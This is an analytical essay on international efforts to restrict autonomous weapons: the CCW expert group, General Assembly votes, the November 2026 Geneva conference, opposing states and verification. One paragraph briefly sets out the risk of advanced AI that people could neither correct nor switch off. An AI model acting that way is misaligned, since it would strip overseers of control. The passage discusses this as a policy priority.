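Advocates rarely compare autonomous weapons with other AI problems. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues did so explicitly in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024). They argued that the weapons had received less attention than superintelligence, but that the danger was nearer and predicting it required fewer assumptions about future technology. AI has become far more capable since they wrote, so the difference in timing has narrowed.

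A nearer danger gives governments something definite to work on, though being nearer doesn't make it greater. Diplomats have a draft definition of autonomous weapons, a convention they could add a protocol to, and precedents for restricting particular arms. A treaty about superintelligence would be much harder to write, because people disagree about what superintelligence would be and how to recognise it. But the talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced a treaty, so having an existing forum helps less than it might seem.

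Aguirre's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk* makes the fullest case to people who worry mainly about human extinction. He asked them to move autonomous weapons higher on their list, not to put them first. One of his reasons was that a treaty would be practice for governing more advanced AI, which also involves rivalry between states, secrecy and systems that people struggle to control. One reader objected that the institute had not shown that more legislation would work or do more good than harm. Trying for a treaty could also make later agreements harder, since a long failure might persuade governments that agreements on AI are hopeless.

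Aguirre's other main reason was the risk of nuclear war. Suppose a conventional war kills *N* soldiers, with a probability *p* that it escalates into a nuclear war killing *M* people. Replacing the soldiers with machines saves those *N* lives but raises the probability of escalation to *q*. The switch causes more expected deaths than it prevents if (*q* − *p*) × *M* is greater than *N*. With 50,000 soldiers and a billion nuclear deaths, any rise above 0.005 percentage points is enough.

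The same calculation would count in favour of the weapons if they made escalation even slightly less likely. Aguirre expected them to make it more likely, because machines fighting one another would act too fast for people to intervene. kbog accepted that escalation could speed up, but replied that governments can settle a dispute over lost machines more easily than one over dead soldiers. The calculation depends almost entirely on how often autonomous weapons cause escalation, and neither had data on that.

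kbog also doubted that safer wars for soldiers would mean more deaths overall. If half of those who die in wars are civilians, and machines replaced every soldier, wars would have to become more than twice as common before total deaths rose. But this assumes that both sides can afford the machines. If only the richer side has them, the other side's soldiers still die, and the richer side has less reason to avoid war.

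Someone persuaded by the nuclear argument might still not choose a treaty. In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, Ruhl (2022) advised donors to fund research on strategic risks and confidence-building measures between key states rather than multilateral efforts.

The case for putting loss of control over advanced AI first is that a system people could neither correct nor switch off might endanger everyone, whereas drone swarms alone probably would not. Even a small chance of that outcome could outweigh the likely deaths from autonomous weapons, if political effort can reduce that chance. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on both issues. The page for its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016) also lists a September 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public supports it. A year later, the institute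 cosponsored a forum in New York at which ministers called for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. A foreign ministry with two arms-control diplomats may have to choose between the issues, even though an organisation with enough money and staff can work on both.

Judged by near-term harm, decision-support systems have a stronger claim to urgency than autonomous weapons. Armies already use them in several wars, and they almost certainly shape more strikes than fully autonomous drones, whose use against people remains unconfirmed. The proposed bans don't cover these systems because a person formally approves each attack. Russell told Crowder that he had no objection to military AI that analyses intelligence or helps with tactics. His concern was scale, and he assumed that human approval would limit it. But an officer who approves a machine's suggestions in seconds can approve a great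 many targets, so some of his argument about scale applies to decision-support systems too. They are also harder to regulate, because a treaty would have to specify how much time and information the officer needs.

Surveillance affects far more people than either. A city's face-recognition cameras can scan everyone who walks past, in peacetime as well as war, and a government can use the results to find its critics. Most of the people scanned will never come near an autonomous weapon. Someone who puts the weapons first has to weigh death much more heavily than the loss of privacy and political freedom. The two problems also overlap, since a regime has to identify its opponents before it can send drones after them.

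## The United Nations treaty effort and the states that oppose it

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since May 2014, at first informally and then in the Group of Governmental Experts under a December 2016 mandate. In that time, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have agreed on two non-binding texts about these weapons.

### From guiding principles to a draft agreement

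In 2019 CCW states adopted eleven guiding principles. They agreed that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for using them, and that states should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring them. They also agreed not to hamper peaceful uses of the technology. The principles don't prohibit any weapon or specify how much control a person must have, so a government that thought existing law was sufficient could accept all eleven.

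At the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties in November 2023, the states asked for something closer to a treaty. They told the expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Because an instrument can be a treaty, a set of guidelines or a political declaration, opponents of a treaty could take part. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024, a single draft that he kept revising as governments proposed changes. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

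The report defines autonomous weapons, requires control and human judgment in using them, and includes measures to reduce risks and provisions on accountability. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records a mixed reaction. Almost everyone welcomed the agreement, but many then listed what had been given up to reach it. Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which every earlier draft had contained. Norway regretted the absence of a requirement that a person authorise material changes to a weapon's targets. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and Løvold identifies the United States and Russia as the states that were weakening the text.

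These cuts removed a central part of what the Red Cross wanted, a ban on unpredictable weapons, even though it had broad support in the group. The group never took up the other ban, on weapons that target people. Part of the idea behind the first ban remains, because the chair said the risk measures rest on a requirement that the weapons' effects "can be understood". Delegates disagreed about whether the text kept the two-tier approach of prohibitions and restrictions. France and Spain thought it did, while Cuba regretted that it didn't.

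### The appeal for a treaty by 2026

In October 2023, Guterres and the Red Cross president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on governments to conclude negotiations on a binding treaty by 2026. Even if governments had opened negotiations in November 2026, they would have missed that deadline. Some news reports, including the one by ABC News, mistakenly describe 2026 as the deadline for starting talks.

In den Bosch acknowledged in March 2026 that the deadline would realistically pass without a treaty, according to ThePrint. He also noted that the deadline was not part of his group's mandate. Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026. Two weeks later, Austria's delegate described it as a call to conclude negotiations "as soon as possible".

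### What the General Assembly votes decided

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block it. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, in December 2023. The Assembly stressed the urgent need to address the problem and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. The resolution did not open negotiations, set a deadline or create any legal obligation.

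The Assembly has returned to the subject every year. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all member states, votes in the autumn on what to recommend, and the plenary usually votes in December. The totals below give votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Yes |
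| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Yes |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | No |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Expected in December | No |

The United States changed sides in 2025, under a new administration. The resolutions also became more demanding. In 2024 the General Assembly arranged consultations in New York, open to every member state. In 2025 it asked CCW states to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots reported. In October 2026 the First Committee called on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The five votes against it came from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

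Those 163 votes do not mean that 163 governments want a treaty, because the word "instrument" could also cover guidelines. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) provides a better measure. It counts 130 countries that have expressed support for a legally binding agreement, including some that are not parties to the CCW. The coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the November conference, gave a lower number. In August, just over 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. For the CCW, 66 is the most useful figure, because those states are a narrow majority of its 128 parties and had accepted a particular starting point.

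### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide what would follow the expert group's report. Many governments refused to continue as before. The Red Cross's representative had already said, in about a dozen different words, that the group's old mandate was finished.

Austria and the six states that joined its proposal wanted a new CCW protocol, with 25 days of negotiation and a finished draft in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee responsible, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. A clear majority backed his plan early in the week.

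Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. Diplomats had expected it to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026). By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of Peru's proposal in square brackets to show that they had not agreed on it. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported on Friday that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal.

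By Løvold's account, supporters of a treaty then gradually gave way. The "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, both phrases were gone. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with 2028 as the target date. Whether that instrument will be legally binding remains open, as CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) noted.

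The loss of "negotiate" may matter less than the argument over it suggests. In 2019, at Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a binding treaty five years later. But that committee's mandate called for a convention. The Geneva mandate calls only for an instrument, drops the reference to prohibitions and still requires consensus. The United States or Russia can therefore take part until 2028 and then refuse a treaty.

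Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably. The change in mandate supports her view, since the new one covers a whole instrument rather than only elements of one. Tegmark complained that states had agreed merely to keep talking. It won't be clear which of them is right until governments have to decide whether to be bound by an instrument.

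### The opposing states and their reasons

*US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Israel shares the American and Russian view that existing law is enough. However, the three states do not all want the same thing, and India and China hold other positions.

Russia rejects new rules most plainly. Its delegate said in September that he saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm that international humanitarian law exists to limit. Russia accepts that people must control the weapons but wants each state to decide how, which undercuts its claim that existing law is enough. The law will restrain two armies very differently if one thinks control means approving a list of possible targets and the other thinks it means switching the weapon on.

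The United States presents its objection as a matter of timing. In September its delegate praised the agreed definition, then said the experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when armies should review a modified weapon. The delegate suggested a mandate of several years, more sessions, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The request is reasonable, since a badly drafted rule on modified software could require a new legal review for every minor update. But Norway replied that governments could settle such questions during negotiations, with experts meeting alongside, as they did when drafting the CCW protocol on explosive remnants of war. The United States also implicitly concedes that existing law needs explaining, but leaves open whether the explanation should be binding.

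The argument that definitions are premature has been weaker since September, because all the governments have now accepted a definition. They include the United States, which said that agreement on one had "long eluded" the group. Governments still disagree about what to prohibit, but states normally resolve that kind of disagreement by negotiating.

The United States has also made a humanitarian argument, telling the expert group in 2018 that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties, for instance through munitions that disarm themselves and software that helps commanders notice civilians. This is a serious objection to a total ban but a much weaker one to requiring predictability, because a government that expects its weapons to be more precise should also expect to know what they will do. A military might still resist the requirement if it feared that no system using machine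 learning could meet a strict version of it.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's own rule, Directive 3000.09, required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and required senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It did not ban them, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress or any ally. Conditions set by suppliers are not a dependable substitute for law, as a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic showed. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A California court found one designation unconstitutional in August, but an appeals court upheld a parallel one in September, and that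 ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Israel said little in September about the weapons themselves. Its delegate stressed that governments should not read the report as prejudging the nature of any agreement. Israel wants to continue the discussions in the CCW, but it joined Russia and the United States in voting against the October resolution.

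**India** voted against the 2023 resolution but was not among the five states opposed in October 2026. It wants the expert group to continue deliberating and to compare how governments apply the principles they have already agreed. India's ambassador warned against stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research, and said that states "inhabit different security realities". India has two nuclear-armed neighbours, so this concern is reasonable. It is relevant to how strict a treaty should be, but it doesn't explain why India would be less safe under rules that also bound those neighbours.

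**China**'s position is the hardest to classify. It abstained in 2023, and in September it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW, as long as states agreed on the next mandate by consensus. In 2018 China had said it favoured a ban on using autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would have covered few real ones. One criterion was that the weapon be impossible to switch off, which few commanders would want. China can therefore support a prohibition in principle without giving up much.

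Singapore, which does not oppose binding rules, made perhaps the best case for waiting. Its delegate said that a treaty without the states most capable of developing and operating these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". Austria argued against waiting, saying that another round of discussions would not resolve what the last one had left open. Waiting may bring in the powerful states if they want better drafting, but it gives them more time to buy the weapons if they don't want limits.

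### Whether anyone could verify a ban

Since a software change can make a drone autonomous, inspectors would have to check its code. They could compare the code with a registered copy, but the army could load another version after the inspectors left. Few governments would show a rival their targeting software, because it might reveal how to deceive the weapon.

Sceptics conclude that rivals would cheat. In the simplest model, a state is deterred only if the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty exceeds what it gains by cheating. If the chance is one in twenty, the penalty must be more than twenty times the gain. An army whose drones keep losing their radio links to jamming could gain a great deal from autonomous ones, and other states might be able to threaten little more than condemnation.

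Unverified treaties have a mixed record. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and secretly violated it with a huge weapons programme. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, yet armies have not fielded such lasers as standard weapons. Armies probably had less use for blinding lasers than they now have for autonomous drones.

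Large-scale use would be harder to hide, however. An army could conceal a few autonomous strikes almost indefinitely, but to use tens of thousands of autonomous drones it would need factories, training manuals and crews who know how the weapons work, and its enemy would capture some of the drones with their software intact. A treaty could therefore offer some protection against the mass use that Russell feared, even if it missed isolated violations.

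Requiring each weapon to log what its sensors detected and why it fired would also help, because investigators could ask for the log after a suspicious strike. A state could withhold or falsify it, but commanders would find it harder to claim that nobody knew what had happened. Governments dropped traceability and other requirements from the September report, so the agreed text does less to address the difficulty of checking a ban.

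The difficulty of verifying compliance is a good reason not to rely on a treaty for security, but a weaker reason not to have one. Compliance with existing humanitarian law is no easier to verify, and the states that raise this objection do not propose abandoning that law.

### A treaty without the main producers

Supporters could still try to start negotiations under the CCW without consensus. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN must convene a conference if a majority of parties agree. Stop Killer Robots put that majority at 65 parties and counted 66 as ready to negotiate. That margin is thin, and a government that likes the draft may not want to defy the United States and Russia over it. States at the conference would also face the old dispute over whether they can adopt a protocol without consensus.

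The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote when states cannot reach consensus elsewhere. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. However, they already had a complete treaty and the support of the United States.

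Willing states can also negotiate by themselves, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions. In October 1996, Canada invited them to draft the landmine treaty, and they finished it within a year. Norway led the later effort on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither treaty, so neither binds them.

Both treaties nonetheless changed what many armies did. Members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them almost disappeared. The United States joined neither treaty, but in 2014 it gave up using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. The next president dropped that policy, and his successor restored it. Restraint weakened after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states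 have since left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be more fragile than either. Autonomous drones are harder to identify than landmines, and they are becoming more useful, while most armies could do without landmines. A treaty without the main producers would also do little about mass production, the danger that worried the researchers in 2015. It could still stop its members from making, buying or exporting the banned weapons, and it would give them an agreed standard to hold non-members to.

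Even some supporters of binding rules don't want to move the talks out of the CCW. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September but cautioned against doing so, because separate forums could deepen the divisions between states. France said it could support negotiations but would work towards any mandate that everyone accepted. Signatures from arms-producing countries like France would matter far more to a treaty negotiated outside the CCW than another dozen from states that were never going to build the weapons.
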